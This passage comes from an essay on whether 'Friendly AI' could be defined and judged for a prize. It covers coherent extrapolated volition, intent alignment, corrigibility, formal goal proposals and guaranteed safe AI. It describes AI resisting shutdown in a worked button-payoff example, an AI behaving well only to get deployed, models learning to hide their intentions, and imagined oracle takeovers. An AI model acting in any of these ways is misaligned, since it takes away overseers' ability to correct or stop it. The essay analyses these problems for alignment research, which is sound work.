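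Few moral disputes are that simple, and Yudkowsky couldn't think of a real one that people had argued entirely on such terms. He asked whether a doctor is unfriendly for giving a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who requested it with full understanding. A judge could observe everything about the case and would still have to decide for themselves whether the injection was a harm.

Yudkowsky thought that probably at least 95% of people would agree that exterminating humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis is unfriendly, and he set that level of agreement as the minimum for a definition. This standard is enough to rule out an AI that cares only about cats. But no serious entrant would submit a system that openly planned an extermination, and the entries that reached a judge would mostly raise questions on which people agree much less.

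For the harder questions, the book proposes looking at what all humans have in common. If everyone's preferences could be combined, selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, because each person favours somebody different, while altruistic wishes would add up. Yudkowsky compared the result to a laser beam but gave no way to measure it. So a definition that had started with visible behaviour came to depend on something a judge couldn't see.

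### What people would want if they knew more

Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a friendly AI should do what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were more like the people we wish we were. The AI should follow those wishes only as far as they would agree with one another.

In Yudkowsky's example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. A judge can check this by opening the boxes and asking Fred. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and he is asked what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. He would need years of education to answer, and he might not recognise the person he had become.

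Yudkowsky called this gap "distance". It is short if Fred would readily agree with the answer once somebody explained it, and long if he would find the answer incomprehensible. Yudkowsky named two other difficulties, "spread", which is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, and "muddle", which is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when someone wants a banana only until he gets one.

A judge can check short-distance extrapolations fairly well. At long distances, even a correct answer would baffle Fred, so his objections prove nothing, and a correct extrapolation and a malfunction could look alike. Yudkowsky knew that naming a process doesn't guarantee what it does. He wrote that one could give the same name to a program that imagines Fred as a potted plant and interprets the waving of his leaves.

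His safeguards are easier to test than the extrapolation. The AI should need much more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent something. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should stop or call a programmer rather than guess. A judge could give it such cases and check whether it does either. Passing would show that the AI is cautious, but not that it is right when it acts.

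A prize has to start with a definition of Friendliness, though Yudkowsky thought the subject received too much attention. He called arguing about it "easy, fun, and distracting", and thought it was harder to design any lasting goal for an AI that wouldn't lead it to wipe out the human species. He may well have been right about the engineering.

### A desirable utility function, and Hallquist's complaint

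A paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon defined Friendly AI as "an AI with a stable, desirable utility function". A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and an AI built around one chooses the action with the highest expected number. Chris Hallquist's LessWrong post *Work harder on tabooing “Friendly AI”* lists this definition alongside two others. The Singularity Institute's website described an AI whose actions are beneficial on the whole, and a paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described AI systems "designed to be of low risk".

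Hallquist complained that neither paper kept to its own definition. Armstrong and his co-authors were writing about an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They argued that anybody who could design a friendly oracle could most likely design a friendly AI without that restriction, so there would be no need for the oracle. This argument makes sense if "friendly" means having a safe utility function, but not if it means low risk, since an oracle might be low risk only because it stays confined. Muehlhauser and Salamon seemed to treat a "Nanny AI", meant to watch over humanity, as something other than a Friendly AI, although their definition allows a Nanny AI to have a stable and desirable utility function.

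The distinction matters, though Hallquist admitted that it may sound like nitpicking. Everyone agrees that AI should benefit people. If a writer uses "Friendly AI" for both that goal and one particular design, readers may think they have already agreed to the design, and the writer doesn't have to argue for it. A prize would turn this confusion into a legal dispute, because a judge using the low-risk definition could award it to a well-boxed oracle that a judge requiring a desirable utility function could reject.

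The replies only partly cleared up the confusion. One of the oracle paper's authors said they had meant the definition to involve a utility function. Muehlhauser said that building a Nanny AI might require solving every problem that Friendly AI involves, and that a Nanny AI would therefore be a Friendly AI. Another reader objected that this conclusion doesn't follow. Muehlhauser also said that Friendly AI might turn out to be an incoherent idea, because perhaps only something like coherent extrapolated volition would be good for humanity, and perhaps nobody will ever make sense of combining and extrapolating human values.

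A judge can read the utility function if the designer has written it into the program, but otherwise can't infer it from the machine's behaviour. A commenter in the same thread observed that one can describe any machine as maximising utility by scoring whatever it does as 1 and everything else as 0. Another replied that this no more makes it a utility-based machine than sticking a hamburger on a car makes it a hamburger-based car. So the judge can always find some function that fits the behaviour, but has no reason to believe that the machine uses it. Even a judge who knew the real function would still have to decide whether it was desirable.

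One reader in the thread also argued that anyone who knew exactly what "Friendly AI" meant would already have built it, which would rule out a prize. The reader compared it with quicksort, a method of putting a list in order, because anyone who knows exactly what "quicksort" means can already write the program. Another reader replied that Friendly AI corresponds to what people want from quicksort, a sorted list, which one can recognise without knowing how to sort. The reply seems right, and prizes are possible because people can recognise a result they don't know how to produce. But a sorted list is unusually easy to check, since the only test is that no item comes before one it should follow.

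### Trying to do what the operator wants

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, proposed a narrower target, now usually called intent alignment. An AI is aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Suppose the AI buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The AI is still aligned, because it was trying to get H what H wanted. Learning more about H would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

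This definition lets researchers work on an AI's motives without also having to solve moral philosophy. It is awkward for a judge, because a bad result doesn't count against the AI if it was an honest mistake, and a good result doesn't count in its favor if the AI behaved well only in order to be deployed. An AI doctor that sincerely tries to help but prescribes the wrong drug would pass, though it would fail under the 2001 definition because it harmed the patient.

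Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise" and didn't think a judge could infer an AI's motives from the goal its developers had trained it for. Evolution shaped humans to have children, but it would be wrong to conclude that they are motivated to have as many as possible. He thought the phrase "what H wants" was an even bigger problem than "trying".

Companies that run AI agents face a practical version of this problem. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions to check whether it is interpreting the user's instructions properly. The monitor can stop a conversation, but a flag means only that somebody should look at what the agent did, not that the agent went against its instructions. An outside judge would usually have less access than OpenAI does and would have to give a final answer.

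One remedy is to drop the word "trying". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current research in practice covers only whether an AI "behaves as intended", because scientists largely don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Großmann cites it as an example of a definition that counts unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment even if it harms nobody.

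Behaviour is much easier to check than motives. For example, a judge can see from a log whether an agent opened a file without permission. But with this change, the definition includes an AI that behaves well for the wrong reasons, which Christiano's wording excluded. The judge must also establish what people intended. Großmann warns that an intention could be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless somebody records the intention beforehand, people can later claim that almost any harm was unintended.

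Who counts as the operator can also change without anyone noticing. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano starts with an AI that does what "you" want, but soon talks about what "we" want, and then about an AI at cross purposes with humanity. His funding note *AI alignment topics* defines alignment more broadly still, as building systems that "robustly advance human interests". Moving from "you" to "we" in a prize announcement could change the winner, though nobody would mind it in conversation.

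### Willingness to be corrected

Corrigibility comes closest to Kremer's two markers. The people responsible for an AI tell it to stop or to accept a change to its goals, and the judge watches what it does. He can repeat the order halfway through a task, or when the AI has a strong reason to finish, and he doesn't need a theory of what is good for people.

The judge still has to decide whose shutdown orders count, since the company's directors might order a shutdown that the government forbids, or a thief might have the password. He also has to decide whether an AI passes if it accepts every shutdown order but is so persuasive that nobody ever gives one. And an AI that stops when it has no choice may not stop once it is powerful enough to refuse.

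The larger difficulty is that corrigibility ensures almost nothing about whether the results are good. A corrigible AI controlled by a tyrant does what the tyrant wants. Corrigibility can even conflict with Friendliness as Yudkowsky first imagined it. His "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. A judge who used corrigibility as the test would have to fail that AI if it resisted the programmers' correction. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to notice when its programmers got a sinking feeling about its design, and to rewrite itself accordingly. An AI can satisfy both wishes except when the programmers are mistaken and have no such feeling.

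### One order, five rulings

Suppose the owner of an online casino tells an AI to find customers who have tried to stop gambling and send each of them a free bet at the hour they are most likely to give in. The country's law allows this. The AI does it very well, the owner is delighted, and several thousand people lose their savings.

Under the 2001 definition, the AI has harmed people, and most judges would fail it. An entrant could point out that the customers placed their own bets, and that Yudkowsky wrote in his short summary of ending *involuntary* pain. The judge would have to decide how voluntary an addict's bet is.

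Coherent extrapolated volition probably gives the same ruling. Yudkowsky imagined a similar case in which Fred decides to kill Steve and claims to be protecting others. Anyone who could look inside Fred's mind would see that he simply hates Steve, and that without the hatred he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concluded that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. The gamblers would presumably reject their bets in the same way, and the owner might reject the order if he were the person he wishes he were. But the judge can only guess at this, because he can't look inside anyone's mind.

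A judge can't use the utility function definition to reach a ruling without more information. The AI may highly value the owner's profits or obedience, or it may value the customers' welfare and have miscalculated. All three utility functions could produce the same messages, and the sponsor hasn't said to whom the function must be desirable.

The case clearly passes as intent alignment. The AI tried to do what its operator wanted, and it succeeded. If the operator is "we", meaning humanity, the case probably fails.

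Obeying this order shows very little about corrigibility, which depends on whether the AI would have stopped if the owner had changed his mind halfway through. An AI that refused to send the messages could also be corrigible if it let the owner switch it off or retrain it.

Whether the sponsor should pay depends on what the sponsor wanted. The AI qualifies if theinte​nded goal was a dependable tool, but not if it was an AI that is good for people, because this one ruined several thousand people at its owner's request. It is reasonable to hold the owner responsible, since the AI worked properly, and Jha and colleagues treat malicious use as a separate source of harm for much the same reason. But assigning responsibility doesn't settle which kind of AI the sponsor wanted. Requiring the AI to obey the law wouldn't have prevented the harm, because the AI broke no laws.

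### Breaking definitions for sport

Members of LessWrong once looked for a definition by holding a contest, *The Friendly AI Game*. One player proposes a goal for a superhuman AI as precisely as possible, and the others explain how an AI pursuing that goal would do something hideous. The organiser thought it unlikely that any proposal would survive, and stressed that survival would not prove Friendliness.

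One player proposed an oracle whose only goal is to give correct answers to yes-or-no questions. Others replied that it might convert the solar system into a computer to answer a hard question, or alter people so that they asked easy ones as fast as possible. In another scenario, the oracle takes over human culture and makes it a religious duty to have many children and ask it very simple questions five times a day.

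Another player tried to keep the goal small by having the AI put $100 into a bank account and then shut down. But a small goal doesn't limit the means the AI might use to achieve it. If an ordinary deposit succeeds with 99.9% probability, the AI might start a nuclear war to distract anyone who could interfere, and so gain most of the remaining 0.1%.

The most interesting proposal for a judge was an AI that does nothing its designer wouldn't approve of. It would submit every plan to a simulated copy of the designer inside it. Players soon found that the AI might need approval to ask for approval, and so never do anything. If asking was exempt, the AI might happen on a plan whose wording would persuade the designer to approve anything. It might also make ten thousand individually harmless changes that added up to a catastrophe. One player argued that to summarise such a plan fairly, the AI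 would have to know which details matter morally, and an AI that knew that wouldn't need the supervision. Another objected that a waiter can ask whether a customer minds peanuts without knowing about the customer's allergy. That is a good answer where the AI can guess roughly what might matter. Then somebody said, "Unfortunately, it turns out that you're Stalin." A designer with bad values could approve terrible plans, and careful wording can't fix that.

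Some of these scenarios are jokes, and clever people can invent a disaster for almost any sentence, so the game doesn't show that every proposal would fail in practice. A sponsor could still use it as an easy test before announcing a prize, in the spirit of the small awards that the Clay institute can make for exposing a loophole. The sponsor would do much better to learn the worst reading of a definition from someone who isn't claiming the money.

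One player suggested that answering "maximise our coherent extrapolated volition" should count as cheating. Others then asked whose volition that would be. Some wanted all of humanity's, some preferred their own, and one expected the people who built the first such AI to use theirs.

### Why choosing a moral theory doesn't make a judge neutral

Suppose two systems reach the final. One produces the most total happiness but occasionally deceives people to do so, while the other never deceives anyone but leaves people somewhat less happy. A judge who accepts utilitarianism, the theory that the best action produces the most total wellbeing, would choose the first, and a judge who thinks lying is wrong whatever its effects would choose the second. Even if the judge applied the theory carefully and had no connection with the entrants, the result would still depend on the judge's own moral opinion.

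If the sponsor named the theory in the announcement, the judge would be applying a published rule and could be as neutral as a contract requires. But the sponsor would have taken sides, and people who rejected the theory would have no reason to accept that the winning solution was good for *them*.

Voting doesn't remove the difficulty either. With three finalists, A, B and C, one voter might rank them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three voters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whoever chooses which pair to vote on first can decide the winner. Großmann cites Peter Eckersley, who uses results of this kind to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. Großmann also cites work by Ge and colleagues showing that standard ways of combining people's preferences to train AI can break basic rules of consistency.

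### Three ways round the disagreement

Gabriel proposes looking for fair moral principles, which people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than the true ones. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly favours principles from a fair process of social deliberation, and mentions efforts to collect them from representative samples of the public. A sponsor might convene such a group, publish the principles it chose, and ask the judge to apply them.

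Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one system of values is correct, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. Yudkowsky's own proposals support this objection. In 2001 he imagined two children with a candy bar, one claiming all of it and the other claiming half. Splitting the difference would give the greedier child three quarters, which seems wrong, so he proposed to settle basic questions of fairness by majority. By 2004 he had decided that agreement was not simply a matter of majorities, and that a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, muddled preference of 60%. These two attempts at a fair rule could lead to different AIs for the same population.

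Even so, moving the problem helps a judge more than Großmann allows. A judge can check whether a panel was a random sample, or whether everyone had a vote, much more easily than whether a moral principle is true. It is harder to check whether an AI satisfies a principle such as "treat people with respect", which may have won support partly because it is vague. The people consulted may also change their minds, and the AI may cause the change, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". A persuasive AI could eventually win approval in a fair vote by changing the voters' minds.

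Another approach is to ask what an AI's job requires. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that preferences represent human values only in part, and that an AI should instead meet standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have agreed on. Nursing is an appealing precedent, because a disciplinary board can use written standards and a long record of past cases to rule on whether a nurse behaved properly, without settling moral philosophy.

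The standards are best where the job is most familiar. Yudkowsky's 2001 examples ranged from an AI that runs a city's traffic to one that manages all the matter in a solar system, and the second job has no record of past cases. A role can also be harmful in itself. The casino's AI may have met every standard of its trade. If the sponsor replied that gamblers should have had a say in those standards, the argument about fair procedures would start again.

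The remaining option is to narrow the target, for example to accepting shutdown, reporting its own mistakes, or staying within a list of permitted actions. Großmann, who thinks alignment in general is unsolvable, accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. A judge could properly assess entries for such a prize. The obvious objection is that meeting these targets wouldn't make an AI Friendly, since the casino's AI could meet all three.

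Jha and colleagues object that progress towards one target can be a step back from another. They distinguish an AI that does its tasks reliably, one that doesn't worsen harmful trends in society, and one that won't try to take over. A system that invents fewer facts spreads less misinformation, which is good for society. But it is also more capable, and without specific safeguards, that worries people who fear a takeover. Similarly, training a model to keep its visible reasoning inoffensive may please users while teaching it to hide its intentions. A sponsor could therefore pay for a real success on a narrow target and make the larger problem worse.

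The name matters too. Jha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent", but its rules on audits don't distinguish between these ideals. An auditor might therefore test a model for demographic bias when the concern is whether it can copy itself, or the other way round. A sponsor who pays for reliable shutdown should call it a shutdown prize, or people will think the winning entry is a Friendly AI.

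## Formal definitions and machine-checked proofs

A sponsor could avoid many arguments about wording by writing the target in mathematics, because everyone who evaluates a formula correctly gets the same answer. But the symbols still have to refer to something in the world. In physics, *m* can stand for a mass that anyone can measure. A formula for Friendly AI would need one symbol for a particular person and another for what that person would want on reflection, and nobody knows how to measure either. A few researchers have still tried to write such a formula.

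### Values read from a brain

In 2019 June Ku, a programmer with a background in academic philosophy, released MetaEthical.AI, an ethical goal for an AI written as a computer program. In the introduction to it, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. Given these, the program works in four steps:

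1. For each brain, it looks for a "decision algorithm", an abstract description in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices. The description has to track the brain. Letting the brain run for a moment and then translating its state must give the same result as translating first and then running the description.
2. Many descriptions could pass that test, so the program prefers those that compress the brain's behaviour well and make its owner come out as coherent and rational.
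3. It simulates every way the person could go on from here and combines the values that these future selves end up with. A future self counts for more if it is likely, if it meets the person's own standards for deciding what to value, and if it is still recognisably the same person.
4. It restates everyone's values in terms of events in the world, and merges them with a social welfare function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one ranking.

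The third step is close to what Yudkowsky meant by extrapolated volition. If a smoker wishes he didn't want cigarettes, futures in which he no longer wants them would count for more.

One reader expected the code to contain functions that nobody knows how to compute. Ku knew of only one, which measures the length of the shortest program that produces some data, and an approximation could replace it. The rest would run in principle, though perhaps in "super-duper exponentially exponential" time. About 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, had an automated test, since code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one.

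The impossible running time is less of a problem than it seems, because a specification only has to be correct. But a judge couldn't run the specification to find the correct answer, so an entrant would have to prove that a practical system comes close enough to an ideal that nobody can calculate.

The more serious gaps are in the third and fourth steps. In the discussion under *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a reader asked how the program distinguishes a distortion of someone's values from a genuine change, because "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku answered that a distortion is any change that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. This definition depends entirely on finding those standards in the brain correctly.

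Another reader noticed that the social welfare function only ranked outcomes. A ranking of best, middling and worst doesn't show whether the middling outcome is better than a coin toss between the other two, and an AI faces choices like that all the time. Ku agreed and planned to rank gambles as well. A compiler would not have reported this fault, because the code was consistent. Similarly, the word "adult" in the assumptions leaves children's values out of the calculation, and a judge who checked every line of the code would have no reason to object.

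In *25 min talk on MetaEthical.AI with questions from Stuart*, Ku suggests checking whether the theory in the AI matches what people's concept of "ought" refers to. This would provide the machine validation that a prize lacks. But the check relies on Ku's account of what concepts refer to, so it could miss a mistake in that account.

### The same person, asked a different question

Tamsin Leake's proposal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), is meant to define an AI's goal without describing a mind. Suppose a researcher receives a long file of random digits on Monday and saves a written answer in another file on Friday. The AI's goal depends on what the Friday file would have contained if the Monday file had held a question instead, such as which of two plans the AI should follow.

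The formula covers many possible programs for the physics of the universe, weighting simpler ones more heavily. In each, it locates Monday's digits and Friday's answer, replaces the digits with the new question, runs the physics forward and outputs the new answer. Maria can also reply by asking for another week with another question, and so can pass notes to herself for what would amount to centuries.

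This avoids the hard words quite elegantly, because the formula has to define only two files, not Maria or reflection. According to *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, from Leake's research organisation, data causally linked to a human is an easier target than even a diamond, which one would have to define in terms of physics. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* leaves still more to Maria, including the choice of a decision theory (the rules by which the AI should pick its actions). Leake and Persson write out the mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* and believe most of the critical details are in place.

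They assume that somebody can build an AI that pursues whatever formula it receives, which Orthogonal treats as a separate half of the plan. They also assume that Maria can be trusted. Orthogonal accepts that if the people in the interval wanted as many diamonds as possible, the AI would make diamonds. So the definition contains nothing about what is good for people, and a sponsor who adopted it would have to choose a person and trust her.

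Even "Maria" isn't fully defined. The same digits might exist in a backup or in someone else's simulation, and the formula has to weigh these copies against one another. If it favoured the wrong one, a stranger's answers would steer the AI. The real Maria expected random digits, so a Maria who opened the file and found a question about the future of the world could work out that she was inside a calculation, and it is hard to say how that would affect her. A judge could give the real Maria a few of the questions and compare her answers with the AI's predictions, but only questions she could answer in a week.

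### The user as a cause of the AI

In machine learning theory, proofs that a learning system will do well usually assume that one of its hypotheses describes its environment exactly. That can't be true of an AI in the real world, because the world contains the AI and is much bigger than it. Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborators developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem, as she explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

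An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some things open. Instead of a single probability distribution, it is a set *H* of them, and the agent chooses the action *a* whose worst case is best:

choose *a* to maximise min over *p* in *H* of E*ₚ*[*U*(*a*)].

Suppose a robot knows only that the probability of a bridge holding is between 0.9 and 1. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge holds and −100 if it doesn't, and a detour is worth 2. The robot plans for the worst case, where crossing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it takes the detour. A robot that assumed the midpoint, 0.95, would value crossing at 4.5, so it would cross. Planning for the worst case makes it possible to prove theorems about an agent that doesn't know everything. Kosoy's publications include work on regret bounds, which limit how far an agent can fall short of the best policy open to it.

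Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* adds a way for an agent to find itself in the world. The agent's hypotheses cover both physical states and the results of computations. An operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical universe is running, and the agent is one of them.

The user also needs a formal definition. Kosoy's overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), describes "Physicalist Superimitation", which she calls a hypothesised protocol for learning a user's values and acting on them. The AI would look for agents whose choices caused it to exist, select the user from among them, find the utility function that best explains what the user does, and pursue it. This is a serious attempt to define the user without simply naming a particular person. But an AI owes its existence to many people, including its programmers, the directors who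 paid them and the programmers' ancestors. The protocol therefore needs a further rule, which the mathematics doesn't supply, to determine which of them is the user and so whose values count.

The formalism also conflicts with ordinary human wishes. It requires that running more computations never makes things worse by the agent's preferences. But people often want something not to happen, such as another person's suffering, and this is awkward to express if suffering is a computation. Kosoy has worked on the conflict but has not found a satisfying solution.

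Ku and Kosoy both have to infer what a person wants from what they do or how their brain works. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such inference can be fully objective, because it depends on a formal model of goals chosen beforehand. For example, a tennis player who wins in an hour may have wanted to win, or to win within two hours. The difference is trivial in tennis, but it might matter a lot if an AI pursued the inferred goal much harder than the player ever could.

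### Paying an agent to leave a button alone

A narrower target may be easier to formalise. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would make an AI accept being switched off. A toy version of the problem needs only arithmetic.

An agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and 0 if people shut it down. They press the shutdown button half the time, and the agent loses 1 point if it disables the button. If it leaves the button alone, its expected score is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If it disables the button, it is sure to finish and gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it disables the button.

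The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for being shut down. If the reward is 10, the agent gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, but only 9 if it disables the button. It therefore leaves the button alone and meets the formal condition that an agent should gain nothing by preventing a shutdown.

Suppose the button is broken and the agent would lose 1 point by repairing it. The agent will finish its task and get 10 points if it leaves the button broken, but will get only 9 if it makes the repair. So it leaves the button broken, and nobody can switch it off. A proof checker would still confirm that the agent satisfies the condition.

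A larger reward doesn't help much. The table also includes an option in which the agent gives up 1 point to provoke people into pressing the button, for example by behaving alarmingly.

| Payment for shutdown | Button works: leave it | Button works: disable it | Button works: provoke a press | Button broken: leave it | Button broken: repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **9** | −1 | **10** | 4 |
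| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 | **10** | 9 |
| 14 | 12 | 9 | **13** | 10 | **11** |

With a payment of 14, the agent does repair the button but then provokes people into pressing it. For a payment of *p*, the agent repairs a broken button if 5 + *p*/2 − 1 > 10, which means *p* > 12. It provokes a press if *p* − 1 > 5 + *p*/2, which also means *p* > 12. When the two actions take equal effort, no payment makes the agent want a working button but not want anyone to press it. A suitable payment exists only if provoking people takes more effort than the repair, and alarming people is usually easy.

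Soares and colleagues also wanted an AI to keep its shutdown mechanism working and to make any AI it creates equally willing to be shut down. None of the utility functions they examined met all their conditions.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved that the difficulty is general. Agents that satisfy some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown, even when they must give something up to do so, and more patient agents will give up more. He proposes dropping one of the conditions, that an agent can compare any two outcomes. The agent would have preferences between two futures of the same length but none between a longer and a shorter one. It would then work well for as long as it ran, and wouldn't give anything up to change how long that was. Thornley and colleagues have trained small agents to behave roughly like this in gridworlds, which are simple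 simulated mazes. In the toy example, such an agent would not give up 1 point to disable the button, but it also wouldn't give up 1 point to repair the button unless repairing it was part of its task.

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) turns an existing goal into a corrigible version of itself. The agent predicts how much reward it would get if it could refuse an update to its goal at no cost, and then gets that amount for accepting the update, so it has nothing to gain by refusing. The method can also be extended to any new agents the agent creates, which addresses a condition that defeated the earlier proposals. Two gridworld experiments produced the intended behaviour. But Hudson's definition covers only proper updates, so a sponsor would still have to define whose updates are proper, precisely enough to exclude the thief with the password in the last section.

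Corrigibility has seen real progress and is probably the part of the problem where a formal prize is nearest. People found the gaps by imagining situations, such as a broken button, in which an agent could meet the condition and still do the wrong thing. Checking the original proof would not have revealed the broken button problem, because the theorem didn't include that case.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

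In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", a use of proof that doesn't require a formula for human values. Their systems have three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves like the model.

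An insulin pump is a manageable example. The world model describes how a patient's blood sugar responds to food, exercise and insulin, with allowances for what doctors don't know. The specification might be that the chance of a dangerous low on any day is below one in 100,000. A powerful AI designs the controller, and the hospital uses it only if the verifier accepts an accompanying proof that the controller meets the specification, so nobody has to trust the AI.

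The proof is often a certificate, an object that is hard to find and easier to check. For example, a marble in a bowl loses energy until it comes to rest at the bottom. If an engineer can find a quantity in a power grid that always falls in the same way, the grid must settle down after a disturbance. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects neural networks to find such quantities for systems too complicated for people to analyse, while a small trusted program checks them.

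She also gives an example specification, which sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. This is far more precise than "non-human-harming actions", but no verifier can decide which outcomes are harmful or which baseline to use, so people have to. For example, if the baseline is doing nothing, an AI that withheld a cure would count as doing no harm.

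### What Britain's programme has become

Ammann directs the largest test of this approach, the Safeguarded AI programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that require a proof.

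In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part that would have paid a team to train specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple, then the director, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he probably would not have selected any team, because ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for it to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications and moved the focus to cybersecurity. One of Dalrymple's ideas for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and air traffic control.

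By May 2026 Ammann thought a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now aims to make society more resilient. Power grids, supply chains and medical devices are still on its list for later work.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the need for quick results, and doesn't cite any failure to model the physical world. Even so, the programme has moved towards the area where modelling is easiest, because a computer program, unlike a power grid, is already a formal object.

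### Where the model stops

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world may not behave like the model, in which case the assumption φ in Russell and colleagues' account of a proof would be false. Even computer hardware can behave unexpectedly. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. A program with a flawless proof could go wrong on such a chip, because the proof depends on memory keeping its contents.

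A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. If *M* is the event that the model is adequate, then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | *M*) + P(not *M*).

Suppose a proof shows that the first term is below one in a million, and experts think there is a 1% chance that the model has missed something important. The overall guarantee is then only that the risk is below about 1%, and more work on the proof can't improve it.

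For an insulin pump, 1% might be far too pessimistic, because doctors have measured the relevant quantities in many thousands of patients. For an AI that writes to people, advises governments or does research, the model would have to cover how people react to what they read. Even ordinary industries are hard to model. One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people who work in the drug supply chain before building its models of it. A capable AI makes the problem worse because it searches for the actions that score best in the model, and some of them will score well only because the model is wrong about them.

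Defenders of the approach have good replies for narrow systems. The model doesn't have to be exact, because it can contain a range of possibilities and the proof can cover all of them, as in Kosoy's theory. Ammann also wants a monitor to compare the model with what is happening, so that a simpler backup controller can take over when the two disagree. That works for a pump or a furnace, where switching to the backup is safe and the sensors measure most of what matters. It would work less well for an AI whose harmful effects appear years later, or in something nobody thought to measure. Widening the range also makes safety harder to prove, since a model in which almost anything might happen won't support a proof that anything useful is safe.

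A sponsor could sensibly offer a prize for a controller with a guarantee that holds under a published model of one physical system. A similar prize for Friendly AI would need a model of everything the AI might affect, including the people judging it.

### Rice's theorem and who writes the proof

People sometimes argue that nobody could verify a Friendly AI, even with a perfect specification, because of Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem. The theorem covers any property of what programs do, rather than how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

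A special case shows why. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a given program would ever launch a missile. Take some program *P* that has no access to missiles, and write a new program that runs *P* and then, if *P* finishes, launches a missile. Applying the procedure to the new program would show whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs, so the missile-checking procedure can't exist.

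Rice's theorem is a much weaker objection to a prize than it sounds, because a judge doesn't need to rule on every possible program. The sponsor can require each entrant to supply a proof along with the program and reject any entry without one. The judge then only has to check the proof, which a computer can always do line by line. Rice's theorem still means that some harmless programs will be wrongly rejected because nobody can find a proof for them, but an entrant can often rewrite such a program to make it easier to prove things about.

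*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives a similar history. The old dream of a machine that would do all mathematical reasoning turned out to be impossible in its strongest form, but people built very useful proof assistants anyway. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, adds that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense while looking for a proof, because a small checker will reject it and the AI can try again. A prize judge therefore doesn't have to trust the entrant or the entrant's AI.

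The judge must still confirm that the proof is about the right thing. A program can compare the theorem with a statement fixed in advance, as happened with the Riemann proof, and *Updates* (2026) describes a template that other projects can use for this. With an AI, an entrant might also prove a theorem about one system and deliver another. Ammann lists this as an unsolved problem in her programme, because an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system they receive.

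### What AI can now prove about software

Until recently, the expense of writing proofs was a good practical objection. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, May 2026) still said that companies rarely used verified code in their products because it cost too much.

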